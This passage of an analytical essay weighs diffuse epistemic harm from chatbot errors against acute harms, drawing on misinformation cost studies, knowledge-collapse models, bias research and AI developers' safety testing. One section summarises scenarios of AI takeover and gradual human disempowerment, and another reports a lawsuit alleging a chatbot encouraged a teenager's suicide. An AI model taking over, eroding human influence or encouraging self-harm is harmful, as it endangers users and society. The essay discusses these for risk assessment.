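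Accuracy has no market price of its own. A newspaper subscription also includes crosswords and football reports, and people who pay for a better chatbot may want it mainly for writing code. In principle, an economist could compare two products that differ only in accuracy and see how much more people pay for the more accurate one, but buyers would have to know which one that was.

Economists also infer value from behaviour. To value a park with free entry, they measure the time and money people spend getting there. The equivalent for chatbots is the time users spend checking answers, and only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. The others may value accuracy less than a few seconds of their time, or they may trust the answer and so see nothing to gain by checking. The *Green Book* lists imperfect information among the reasons market prices mislead, because a product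 may be worse for people than they realise. Case B consists entirely of errors that users don't notice, so their behaviour is likely to understate the loss.

Felix Chopra, Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth tested demand for accuracy by offering American Democrats a newsletter about an economic relief plan (*Do people demand fact-checked news?*, 2022). They told some participants that the newsletter was fact-checked. When the stories came from a source on the participants' own side, fact-checking made the newsletter seem more accurate but did little to increase demand overall. Demand rose among moderate Democrats and fell among those with strong ideological views.

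Some people would pay to avoid a correction. An economist who defines a loss as whatever someone would pay to avoid must conclude that these people lose nothing by being wrong, or even gain. I doubt a risk assessor could accept that conclusion for a false belief about a medicine. It is at least arguable for a false belief about the opposing party's tax plans, though how these people vote also affects other voters.

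Researchers can ask people directly what they would pay to avoid a harm, but the answers often vary little with the harm's scale. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, they offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. A survey about chatbots would face the same problem with much smaller stakes. If one respondent in twenty offered $10 for better accuracy and the rest offered nothing, the average would be 50 cents. A few people who answer out of politeness could therefore determine whether Case B counts as worse than ten deaths.

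The British values for preventing deaths also come from surveys, so they share the weakness. But researchers can check those values against wages in dangerous jobs, where employers and officials record the deaths, while nobody keeps a similar record of false beliefs.

A survey of what people would pay for accuracy would do best to ask about error rates, because telling a respondent which of her beliefs is false corrects it and leaves her nothing to pay for. She could choose between two differently priced chatbots, one making four clear errors per hundred answers and the other five. If other respondents compared chatbots making four and ten errors and would pay about the same amount extra for the more accurate one, the researchers would know that the answers were unreliable. Even reliable answers would measure only what accuracy is worth to the user herself.

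### What the misinformation estimates count

Several published estimates put a monetary cost on misinformation, most of it from people refusing COVID-19 vaccines in 2021. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University estimated that misinformation and disinformation about the vaccines were costing the United States $50 million to $300 million a day. They put the harm from all voluntary non-vaccination at $1 billion a day or more and assumed that misinformation caused 5% to 30% of it, as described in the Epidemiology Monitor's *Hopkins Center Makes Visible The Harms And Costs Of Bad Information*.

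The whole sixfold range comes from that assumed share. The researchers also estimated that misinformation had kept 2 million to 12 million people unvaccinated, also a sixfold range, so the cost is $25 a day for each of them at both ends. The figure includes hospital care, long-term care and the value of lives lost, according to Public Citizen, an American consumer group.

The Council of Canadian Academies (2023) counted much less. It estimated that misinformation cost Canadian hospitals at least $300 million between March and November 2021, excluding long COVID, doctors' pay and delayed operations. ScienceUpFirst's *The cost of misinformation* describes the scenario behind this estimate. If misinformation had not led people to think the pandemic was a hoax or exaggerated, 2.35 million more of them could have been vaccinated, and 2,800 fewer people would have died. The $300 million does not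 include a value for those deaths, which at $10 million each would add $28 billion, roughly a hundred times the hospital cost.

An American study has the same gap. Higgins, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation about COVID-19 Vaccines Cost the United States $2 Billion*, simulated the 2021 epidemic with and without vaccine misinformation. They attributed 66,000 hospital stays to the misinformation, at a cost of $2 billion, or about $6 per American. The conference version, *Cost of Vaccine Misinformation on the US Healthcare System*, also reports 45,000 avertable deaths. At the transport department's 2021 value of $11.8 million per death, those deaths would cost $531 billion, or about $1,600 per American. Counting life years would give a lower figure, because COVID-19 killed mostly older people, but the deaths would still far outweigh the hospital bills.

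All these estimates depend on how many people would have accepted the vaccine had they not believed false claims about it. Someone who already distrusts the government may believe a rumour because it justifies a decision she has made, in which case removing the rumour would change little. The estimates also depend on how misinformation is defined. If the Facebook study's 3 million lost vaccinations divide in the same 46-to-1 ratio as its effects on intention, the falsehoods that fact-checkers had flagged account for only about 64,000 of them.

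The estimates put a monetary value on illness and death, but not on being misinformed itself, so they apply mainly to the version of Case B in which errors cause untraceable deaths. The Canadian figures imply one death for every 840 people whom misinformation kept from vaccination. At that rate, a chatbot would cause ten deaths if it dissuaded 8,400 people from vaccination, or one in every 24,000 of its users. Most errors are much less dangerous than refusing a vaccine in a pandemic, and a chatbot may also persuade hesitant people to accept one. Still, a very small number of errors on a dangerous subject could make Case B as deadly as Case A.

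### Harms without a price

The British government faced a wider range of harms when it assessed the cost of regulating online platforms. It could not predict how much harm the law would prevent, so it used break-even analysis to work out how much the law would have to prevent to justify its cost. For an early draft of the law, the government's *The Online Safety Bill* put this at 3.1% of the harms it had priced, or about £201 million a year.

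It had priced seven harms: the sexual abuse and exploitation of children, modern slavery, hate crime, illegal drug sales, online bullying, online stalking and the intimidation of public figures. Disinformation was not among them. Most of the seven are crimes against particular people, and the Home Office already publishes costs for many offences, which probably made them easier to include.

The final Act addresses more harms than the seven that officials had priced for the draft. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Online Safety Act 2023 RPC opinion*, they include terrorism, material that encourages suicide or eating disorders, and harmful health content that children might see. None of these was among the seven. The health content comes closest to epistemic harm.

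By October 2024 the required reduction had fallen to 1.3%, according to *Online Safety Act* (2024) by DSIT, the UK government's technology department. But the government's *Online Safety act enactment impact assessment* put the benefit needed at £345 million a year, up from the earlier £201 million. The percentage fell only because the total value of the priced harms had risen, from about £6.5 billion a year to about £27 billion if the two sets of figures are comparable. The law looked easier to justify partly because officials had put a higher monetary value on the harms it might prevent.

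The government called its approach very conservative because any benefit from reducing the other harms would be additional. That is a fair argument for deciding whether a law is worth having, but it fails for deciding which harm to reduce first, because a harm without a price adds nothing to the case for any option. A safety team that priced deaths and left beliefs as an unpriced extra would choose to prevent Case A every time.

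Little and MacLennan (2026), in *Valuing Global Safety Topic Note #1*, recommend break-even analysis when evidence about effects is thin. For example, they consider a £10,000 grant to design safer equipment for harbour pilots, who climb between moving ships. At £13,301 per injury, the grant pays for itself if it prevents 0.75 injuries. They judge this plausible because about 400 incidents were recorded in 96,000 transfers in 2022. Comparing the break-even figure with a record makes the method informative, but nobody can yet make that comparison for Case B.

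Little and MacLennan also warn that a money value can make an estimate look more certain than it is when evidence is thin or the causal path is long, and both conditions hold for Case B. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency gave a similar reason for no longer putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It said its earlier practice had given the public "false precision and confidence", according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Yet the evidence on air pollution, which includes long studies of its health effects, is far better than the evidence on chatbot errors.

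The *Green Book* takes the opposite view of risks to life, on the ground that leaving them out would in effect value safety at zero. An uncertain harm can be given a range of values instead of being left out. The range for Case B would have to include both zero and values well above 71 cents per user, since a few wasted minutes per user or a very small number of untraceable deaths would be enough to exceed that amount.

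## What does a sum of individual losses leave out?

Even if all 200 million users in Case B could say exactly what accuracy is worth to them, the total could be too low, because people also depend on what others believe. For example, a well-informed voter still lives under the government that misinformed voters help to choose.

Hedoin's *On the Production and Dissemination of Knowledge in the AI Era* describes knowledge as a non-rival good: one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. An accurate encyclopedia entry can serve a billion readers, so damage to it can harm all of them. The same is true of reliable newspapers and of a general habit of checking claims. Smuha calls harm to such shared goods societal harm. It is unclear from the description of Case B whether any occurred.

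If an AI system caused diffuse epistemic harm, the damage could exceed the losses users would report, because people pass errors on to others and the damage may grow faster once it passes a threshold. Societies also need reliable information to correct their other mistakes, and people whose beliefs have changed may not notice that they have lost anything.

### Passing errors on

The Victorian mathematician Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief*, described a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford thought careless belief did harm even when nobody drowned. In a passage that The Spectator quoted in January 1877, he warned that a credulous society would "lose the habit of testing things and inquiring into them". Lying also works better among credulous people, so everyone who stops checking makes it slightly more worthwhile.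 Economists call such a side effect on other people an externality.

Its size depends on how far errors travel. Suppose everyone who picks up a false belief passes it on to r other people on average, and they do the same. Each misled user then leads to this many believers in total:

1 + r + r² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, there are two believers for every user the chatbot misled, counting the user. A user who says what a more accurate chatbot would be worth to her will probably leave out the other believer. But nobody has measured r for chatbot errors, and it may be close to zero, since people never mention most of what they read and their friends sometimes correct them.

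Writers can spread an error much further. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article herself. AI-text detectors would not flag the article, although its substance came from the model. Later models may then learn from it. Journalists who rely on Google's top results can narrow public knowledge in the same way, but AI makes derivative articles much cheaper to produce.

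The way people pay for news also creates an externality. *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) presents an economic model in which news producers earn money from visits and AI can endanger that income. A reader who gets the story from an AI summary saves a few seconds and would report a gain, while the newspaper has slightly less money for reporting. *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI* (Vincent) discusses a similar "paradox of reuse", in which AI systems that reuse a website's content without attribution weaken the site and eventually themselves.

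### Small steps and sudden failures

Adding up individual losses works best when damage grows in proportion to its cause. Suppose a local newspaper earns $1.2 million a year from visits and costs $1 million to run. If AI summaries take away 5% of its original income each year, the paper still makes a profit after three years. In the fourth year its income falls to $960,000 and it closes. An assessor who looked only at the first three years would find no loss to readers.

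Real newspapers usually lay off reporters before they close, so the damage would be more gradual than this. Damage from errors that people pass on can also accelerate without any sudden failure. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the number of believers per misled user from 2 to 2.5, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the number from 5 to 10. If r reaches 1, the error keeps spreading until no new people are left to reach.

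### When good advice discourages learning

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a formal model in which a threshold arises even though the AI makes no systematic errors. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as a doctor's knowledge of diseases, and specific knowledge, such as the doctor's knowledge of the patient, and specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge.

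A doctor who works through a hard case learns about her patient and also adds a little to what the profession knows. Her contribution is too small to affect her own results, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work. When an AI gives her accurate advice about the patient, she has less reason to make that effort, and the profession learns less.

General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. Its level in the next period, X′, depends on its present level, X:

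1/X′ = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool their knowledge, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how fast the world changes.

Knowledge can collapse if the elasticity of effort is above 4. This elasticity is the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%. When X is very low, the amount lost in each period is roughly proportional to X², so if X halves, people need only a quarter of the effort to maintain it. The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X. With an elasticity of 2, people still make half the effort, which is more than they need, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they make only an eighth of the effort, and knowledge keeps falling to zero.

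If the elasticity is above 4, a community can therefore end up with either high general knowledge or none, depending on where it starts. Once the AI's advice passes a certain accuracy, every community ends up with none. If the elasticity is below 4, communities avoid this collapse, but more accurate advice still reduces their general knowledge. In both cases, welfare generally rises with accuracy at first and then falls.

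The best level of accuracy can be close to the level that causes collapse. When a very large number of people pool their knowledge, the best level is ε ÷ (ε + 1) of the collapse level, where ε is the elasticity. This is 80% at an elasticity of 4 and 90% at an elasticity of 9. A regulator who aimed for the best level without knowing exactly where the collapse level was could easily overshoot.

This model gives a reason to distrust a sum of individual losses, because each user gains from using the AI and would say so in a survey. It also suggests that if a developer corrected all the errors in Case B, people might have even less reason to learn for themselves.

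But the model is purely theoretical and has not been fitted to data. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, identify the elasticity of effort as the crucial unknown and expect it to vary. Licensing, liability and reputation give doctors and engineers reasons to keep learning that many other people lack. The rate at which effort adds to public knowledge would be even harder to estimate. The assumption that specific advice is worthless without general knowledge is also strong. A patient can benefit from the right prescription without understanding the disease, though somebody must understand it well enough to check the prescription.

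The closest real evidence comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite research by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have moved their questions to private chats and company websites instead of thinking less. Other programmers can't read a private chat, so they would still lose what it contains unless an AI company uses it as training data. The fall in questions is evidence for only one link in the model and doesn't show that programmers know less.

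### Cheap answers and narrower knowledge

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, studied a different loss, in which common ideas crowd out rare ones. He represented knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with familiar ideas in the middle and unusual ones in the tails. In each round, 25 simulated people chose whether to sample from the whole curve, take an AI sample from the middle that was easier to get, or learn nothing. The latest 100 samples made up public knowledge.

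Peterson then measured the distance between public knowledge and the true curve on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones and 0.22 when AI samples were 20% cheaper.

People in the simulation could resist this narrowing. They saw how much earlier samples had improved public knowledge, and unusual ideas brought greater rewards once they became scarce. The faster people learned from these results, the less knowledge they lost. Turnover between generations worsened the narrowing because each new generation took the existing range of public knowledge as the full range and searched within it. Without turnover, public knowledge still lost its tails but did not keep narrowing.

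The result also depends on how much the AI leaves out. In the default version, it omits all ideas more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which is over two-fifths of the curve. When it omits only ideas more than two standard deviations away, the effect is minimal. No one knows which setting resembles a current chatbot. Peterson asked two small models from 2023 to list twenty languages, 100 times each. They mentioned Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although more people use sign languages than speak Italian. Current models may do better, and a user who wants a sign language can ask for one.

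Relying on a few AI systems could also narrow public debate. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) warns that if most people get information through the same few models, the companies behind them will influence which subjects the public considers important.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to compare one global AI with several local or specialised sources. People repeatedly average their own beliefs with those of others, while the AI learns from everyone's beliefs and feeds its answer back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, it learns mostly from opinions it has already shaped, and no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across different kinds of society. Replacing the specialised sources with a single global AI makes people less accurate on at least one subject. However, people in this model receive no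 new evidence after the start, so they cannot discover the error by observing the world.

### Correcting other harms

Societies also need reliable information to find and fix acute harms. In Case A, families might speak to reporters, doctors might notice a pattern, and readers might pressure the company. If fewer people believed such reports, the company might take twice as long to fix the chatbot, and ten more users could die. Those deaths would be partly due to the epistemic harm, even though no false statement directly caused them.

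Sceptical content on Facebook seems to have made Americans less willing to be vaccinated during a pandemic, which is some evidence for this dependence. The finding doesn't show whether ordinary chatbot errors weaken a society's response to danger, or how many errors that would take.

This kind of weakening is central to Kasirzadeh's account of catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, that causes human extinction or permanently reduces humanity's potential. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this process to the build-up of greenhouse gases.

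In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, AI has already damaged public discussion, security, privacy, employment and civil rights when a cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Earlier disinformation has left people too distrustful to cooperate, so they struggle to restore order, and the crisis leads to economic collapse and war. The scenario explains how epistemic damage could make another disaster worse. But Kasirzadeh leaves it to other research to determine the critical thresholds, so the scenario can't be used to judge how close any society is to one.

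*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, including beliefs and values. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. The paper argues that if AI systems come to create, select and spread most ideas, a harmful one could survive without benefiting any human community. AI might also produce persuasive falsehoods faster than people learn to resist them.

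Both accounts make much larger claims than anything in Case B. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises them and points out that both assume uninterrupted AI progress alongside a gradual loss of human power. An assessor can accept that false beliefs delay the response to a dangerous product without accepting either account of how civilisation might end.

### Losses people no longer notice

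Surveys of what people would pay for accuracy have a further problem if false beliefs change what people want. Clifford wrote that every belief "prepares us to receive more of its like" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2017). Someone who has absorbed a one-sided account of a subject may find the missing side unconvincing or dull, and would pay nothing for it. The later generations Peterson describes are in a similar position, since they don't know what earlier generations knew.

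The estimated loss could then depend on when users are surveyed. Suppose each of the 200 million users would pay $1 to avoid a narrower view of public affairs but, once their view had narrowed, would pay nothing to broaden it. The total loss would be $200 million if they were surveyed beforehand and zero if they were surveyed afterwards.

Neither answer is always right. People also change their minds because they have learned something, and an assessor who always overrules people who seem content with their new views could call any change of opinion a harm. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture shapes preferences, but argue that we can still study how it affects people's welfare. An assessor can check whether a new factual belief is more accurate than the old one, but it is much harder to judge a change in what people find interesting or worth knowing.

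### Double counting and evidence

Adding a shared loss to a risk assessment can count the same harm twice. If distrust leads to ten deaths from an avoidable disease, those deaths may already be in the assessment of physical harm. Kasirzadeh's five kinds of damage also appear separately in most lists of AI risks. Only the extra damage that arises because they occur together should be added:

Extra damage = damage from all the harms together − sum of the damage each would do alone

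This extra amount could be large, but it could also be zero or even negative if two harms affect the same people.

Another objection is that no evidence could refute the argument. If public knowledge seems healthy, a defender can always say that society hasn't reached the threshold yet. Kasirzadeh considers the related complaint that accumulative risk is too complex to predict. She replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring. Her answer is a good reason to collect data, but it leaves open what data would count against her hypothesis.

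Kallel and El Louadi are more specific about the model of learning effort. They say any of these findings would seriously undermine it:

- Fields that use AI heavily show no fall in public contributions, after allowing for people who have moved elsewhere.
- People use the time AI saves them to make more valuable public contributions.
- AI adds at least as much general knowledge as the human effort it displaces.
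- AI advice in these fields does not get worse over a long enough period.

The last test is the most distinctive, because a believer in steady AI progress would expect the advice to keep improving. It needs a deadline, though, or a defender could always ask for more time.

### Adaptation and benefits

People have adapted to new sources of information before. Kallel and El Louadi recall that Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, worried that writing would weaken memory, and that the printing press caused similar fears. They say this history is a reason to be cautious about new alarms, but that agentic AI differs from books because it can replace reasoning as well as memory.

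The models' results also depend on how they assume people pass on knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* assumes identical groups of people follow one another without overlapping generations, and says that including overlap would change its results on stability. In Peterson's simulation, generational change does harm because the young know only the public knowledge they inherit. Older people who remember what has dropped out of that knowledge could tell them about it.

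People can also return to learning for themselves when AI fails them. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, in which copying others saves effort but leaves a population no better off overall. In the simulations, the paradox remains when people can copy an AI, but disappears when they can relearn for themselves after a copied answer fails. This is encouraging for a programmer whose code crashes, but it helps less in Case B, where users don't find out that an answer was wrong.

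AI also adds to the shared good. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, whose protein structure predictions are available to biologists everywhere. A chatbot can also help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so less effort produces more public knowledge. In their simplified version of the model, the total stock can rise with AI accuracy if these contributions are large enough. Benefits have externalities too, since a user who learns something true from a chatbot may pass it on.

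How much these benefits matter depends on the decision. A company should weigh them against all of a chatbot's harms when deciding whether to release it. The benefits are usually no reason to leave errors about public affairs uncorrected, since the company can correct the errors and keep the benefits. They become relevant if the correction would make the chatbot less useful, for example by causing it to refuse more questions.

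### A threshold in Case B

A threshold makes likelihood relevant to comparing Case A with Case B, even though both harms had already happened. A year of small errors may do no visible shared damage but still leave society closer to a serious failure.

Suppose, with invented figures, that such a failure would cost each of the 200 million users $100, and that the direct loss in Case B is only 10 cents each. The table shows how the comparison changes with the chance that this one year of errors decides whether the failure happens. It uses the break-even value of 50 cents per user for the ten deaths in Case A.

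| Chance of causing the failure | Expected shared loss per user | Total loss per user | Worse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10 cents | Case A |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 cents | 20 cents | Case A |
| 1 in 100 | $1 | $1.10 | Case B |
| Certain | $100 | $100.10 | Case B |

The cases are equally bad when the chance is 0.4%, or 1 in 250, which no existing study could distinguish from zero. An assessor who includes such a small chance of harm must also consider whether the chatbot might prevent the same failure, perhaps by correcting rumours in a crisis. If the two chances were equal, they would cancel out and Case A would be worse.

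If the failure would kill people, it also matters to someone who refuses to add up slight losses. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 extra deaths, for instance because people ignored warnings in a pandemic, means ten expected deaths, the same as in Case A.

The calculation also assumes that the failure would not have happened without the chatbot. Suppose instead that other sources of misinformation would have caused it a year later. If the $100 loss in Case B is spread evenly over 20 years, and society would recover on the same date either way, the chatbot is responsible for only one extra year of failure, or $5 per user. Case B is then worse than Case A only if the chance is above 8%.

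## Are mitigation priorities biased, and in which direction?

Companies seldom decide what to fix by calculating break-even values. Managers react to particular cases, lawyers watch for legal claims, and product teams fix what customers complain about. These habits could lead a company to do too much about Case A and too little about Case B, although some common errors of judgement have the opposite effect. A lopsided budget would not by itself show bias, because there are also good reasons to deal with acute harms first.

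### Identified victims

The "identifiable victim effect" is a supposed tendency to do more for a particular person than for people who appear only as statistics. If risk assessors had it, they would give more attention to a harm to ten named users than to an equally bad harm spread over millions.

The best-known demonstration is an experiment in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). In it, 121 people at a Pennsylvania university received $5 each for filling in an unrelated survey, then a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to the charity Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and description of a little girl, while others gave facts about hunger in Africa. People gave $2.83 on average after reading about the girl and $1.17 after reading the facts.

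Half the participants first read a short lesson about this inconsistency, and they gave an average of $1.36 for the girl and $1.26 for the statistics. The lesson made people more consistent only by making them less generous. An AI company that trained its staff to distrust vivid cases might do less about Case A without doing any more about Case B.

Donors may also respond to information in a photograph, such as the victim's age. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem with a charity appeal for a family that needed a house. Some people read that the family "has been selected" and others that it "will be selected", but nobody learned which family it was. Those who read "has been selected" donated more.

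Later evidence for the effect is much weaker. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying the victim and helping, which accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in helping. The effect was most reliable under narrow conditions, such as an appeal for money with a photograph of a poor child who was not to blame. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed these studies and corrected for journals' preference for positive results, the correlation fell to 0.002.

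Maier and colleagues also repeated the Save the Children experiment and found no support for the effect, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public register of replications. Identification explained about 6% of the variation in donations in the original and an estimated 0% in the replication, with an upper confidence limit of 0.3%. Another classic result, by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, also failed to replicate. When researchers asked 1,835 Americans how much of $5 they would give to save sick children, neither the number of children (one or eight) nor whether they had names and faces made a detectable difference.

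Nearly all of this research concerns small donations, whereas a safety team spends a company's money and has to justify its choices to colleagues. Studies of support for public policies have tended to find that statistics win more support than a single victim does. The effect is therefore weak evidence that assessors favour Case A. If AI companies do give named victims more attention, the more likely reason is that those victims can sue.

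### Large numbers and small shares

People also respond weakly to the number of victims. *Helping one or helping many?* pooled 95 samples with 13,259 participants and found that people helped less as the group in need grew. The survey respondents who offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000 made a similar mistake. An assessor who thought this way would find Case B about as bad with 2 million users as with 200 million. The Alan Turing Institute's formula has the same flaw, because its score for the number of people affected stops rising at a million.

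A different error affects Case A. Small and colleagues describe evidence that people react to the proportion of a group that is harmed, so ten deaths in a community of 200 cause much more concern than ten deaths among many millions. The ten victims in Case A are 0.000005% of the chatbot's users, while the errors in Case B affect all of them. A report that gave both harms as percentages of users would make Case A look trivial. Similarly, OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning sounds much less alarming than 1.2 million people a week.

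An assessor's reaction therefore depends partly on which group she has in mind. If she thinks of the ten victims as a separate group, she sees a group in which everyone has died.

### Overrating other people's gullibility

Many people believe that the media influence others more than themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the third-person effect in 1983. One of his examples came from the battle of Iwo Jima, where Japanese forces dropped leaflets urging a unit of Black American soldiers not to risk their lives for white men. White officers withdrew the unit the next day, although there was no sign that the leaflets had persuaded anyone in it.

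This bias would tend to exaggerate Case B. Sacha Altay and Alberto Acerbi surveyed about 1,200 people in Britain and the United States for *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible* (2023). The best predictor of how dangerous respondents considered misinformation was their belief that other people, especially distant ones, were more vulnerable to it than they themselves were.

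Most people can't be harder to fool than the typical person, so many who think they are must be wrong. But they could be wrong about themselves rather than about others. If a user in Case B were asked whether the chatbot had misled her, she would say no because she has noticed nothing, but she might still be right that it had misled other people. Small and colleagues make a similar point about donors, whose inconsistency doesn't show whether they give too much to identified victims or too little to unidentified ones.

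Misinformation also ranks high in surveys of experts, policymakers and business leaders. It came first among risks over the next two years in the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey of more than 900 of them, according to IISD, a sustainable development research institute. The World Economic Forum (2026) put it second in the next edition, which ranked harmful outcomes of AI in general 30th over two years but fifth over ten.

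The rank depends a good deal on the question. When the World Economic Forum asked respondents to name the top risk for 2026 itself, only 7% chose misinformation, compared with 18% for economic confrontation between states and 14% for armed conflict. Still, leaders have hardly overlooked a risk that ranks second of more than 30, and the AI specialists in the Delphi survey also put disinformation among their main concerns. It is impossible to tell whether they exaggerate the risk without knowing its true size. Respondents may well have been thinking of hostile propaganda, in which case their answers are weak evidence about the ordinary errors in Case B.

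### Lawsuits, headlines and revenue

Legal and commercial pressures probably favour Case A more strongly than any bias in sympathy does. A person who sues for damages normally has to show that the company's actions injured her. The ten families in Case A can at least try to show this. A user in Case B who lost 71 cents' worth of accuracy would find that suing cost more than she could recover. A class action could in principle combine 200 million such losses into a claim for $142 million, but the users don't know that they have lost anything, and their lawyers would have to prove what each user had come to believe or find a way to avoid having to prove it.

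News coverage has similar requirements. A reporter covering a death can give its date, interview relatives and often quote a transcript of the conversation. A reporter could write about Case B only if researchers had first measured it, and nobody has done that for a real chatbot.

A company has little commercial incentive to protect shared knowledge because it collects little of the benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that correcting the errors in Case B would cost $10 million and be worth 50 cents to each user, or $100 million in total. Few users would notice the improvement, so the company might gain only $5 million in extra subscriptions and lose money overall. People who never use the chatbot would also benefit, as would rival developers, whose models would be trained on a web with fewer errors.

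The incentive is stronger when customers can check the answers. A programmer quickly finds out when her code doesn't run, and a law firm that has submitted an invented precedent to a judge is likely to change suppliers. Competition therefore reduces the errors people notice more than the unnoticed errors that make up Case B.

Lawsuits may also influence what companies test. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In October OpenAI announced new tests for mental health and for emotional dependence on the chatbot. The timing fits the idea that companies add safeguards when a harm has an identifiable victim, but OpenAI may have begun the work before the lawsuit.

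Diffuse harms can also prompt testing when they are tied to a public event. Anthropic introduced a new set of election tests with its Claude Opus 5 model in July 2026, a few months before the American midterms. The tests use multi-turn conversations, and Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than its predecessor. Anthropic did not need a report of harm to an individual voter before introducing the tests, but elections have a set date and many journalists cover them.

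### Risks that developers name

If incentives shape priorities, the risks that developers write about might reflect this. *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, compares model cards, the descriptions that developers post with their models on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, with two other sources. These are the MIT Risk Repository, which contains 967 risks from research and industry frameworks, and 869 cases from the AI Incident Database.

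They used GPT-4o to find and classify 37,401 mentions of risk in the model cards. The table gives the share of each source that fell into five of their seven categories.

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
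| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |

The other two categories, discrimination and toxic content and technical failures, made up about 81% of developers' mentions and 51% of incidents.

These figures only partly support the idea that developers neglect diffuse harm. Developers hardly ever mention overreliance or wider social damage, which researchers mention more than ten times as often. But developers mention misinformation more often than researchers do. They usually use the term for invented or inaccurate output, which a developer can see in testing and may regard as a technical fault. The social consequences of such output belong to categories that developers seldom mention.

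Both groups name misinformation less often than it appears in the incident records. But incident records are a poor standard for judging diffuse harm. Rao and colleagues note that systemic harms develop more slowly, are harder to trace and get less news coverage. The 4% of incidents in the socioeconomic category therefore doesn't show that researchers worry too much about it, and the 13% figure for misinformation could be too low.

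The developers' figures are rough in other ways. In about 85% of the model cards with a risk section, that section had no substantive content, mostly because the developer had left the template unchanged. The 37,401 mentions also include copies, so one popular model's description could count many times. In a sample of 50 developer risks, GPT-4o's classifications agreed with human ones 84% of the time. That is enough to establish the gap on overreliance, but not to draw strong conclusions from the gap between 10% and 13% on misinformation. A developer may also mention a risk that no one has spent money on.

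### What the leading companies test

The system cards that companies publish with new models are better evidence about the leading developers because they report actual tests. The table combines cards and related safety documents from August 2025 to October 2026, so it shows the range of each company's tests and policies, not the contents of a single card.

| Developer | Epistemic harms | Acute harms |
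|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Election integrity, political even-handedness, influence operations | Child safety, suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks |
| OpenAI | Factual errors | Self-harm, mental health, sexual content involving minors, violence, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks |
| Google | Harmful manipulation, medical information | Child safety, dangerous content, weapons, cyberattacks |

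By this count there are six epistemic subjects and fifteen acute ones. The totals depend on how finely one divides the subjects, and medical information could reasonably count as either.

Anthropic tests the largest number of epistemic subjects. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results on elections and political even-handedness alongside those on child safety and mental health, and gives them similar space. In one of Anthropic's contents lists, political even-handedness and elections take up about four pages, child safety three, and suicide, self-harm and eating disorders five. A separate test measures how well a model can plan and run a covert influence campaign. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic kept a section on such campaigns in its November card.

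OpenAI's content tests concentrate more on acute harm. In the card for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, OpenAI reported scores in 11 categories, including self-harm, extremism, harassment and emotional reliance, but none for misinformation. In the safety summary for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, OpenAI names violence, fraud and protections for users under 18 as areas of improvement. But a list of content categories can understate a company's attention to accuracy. In the card for the original GPT-5, from August 2025, OpenAI also reported how often the model made factual errors.

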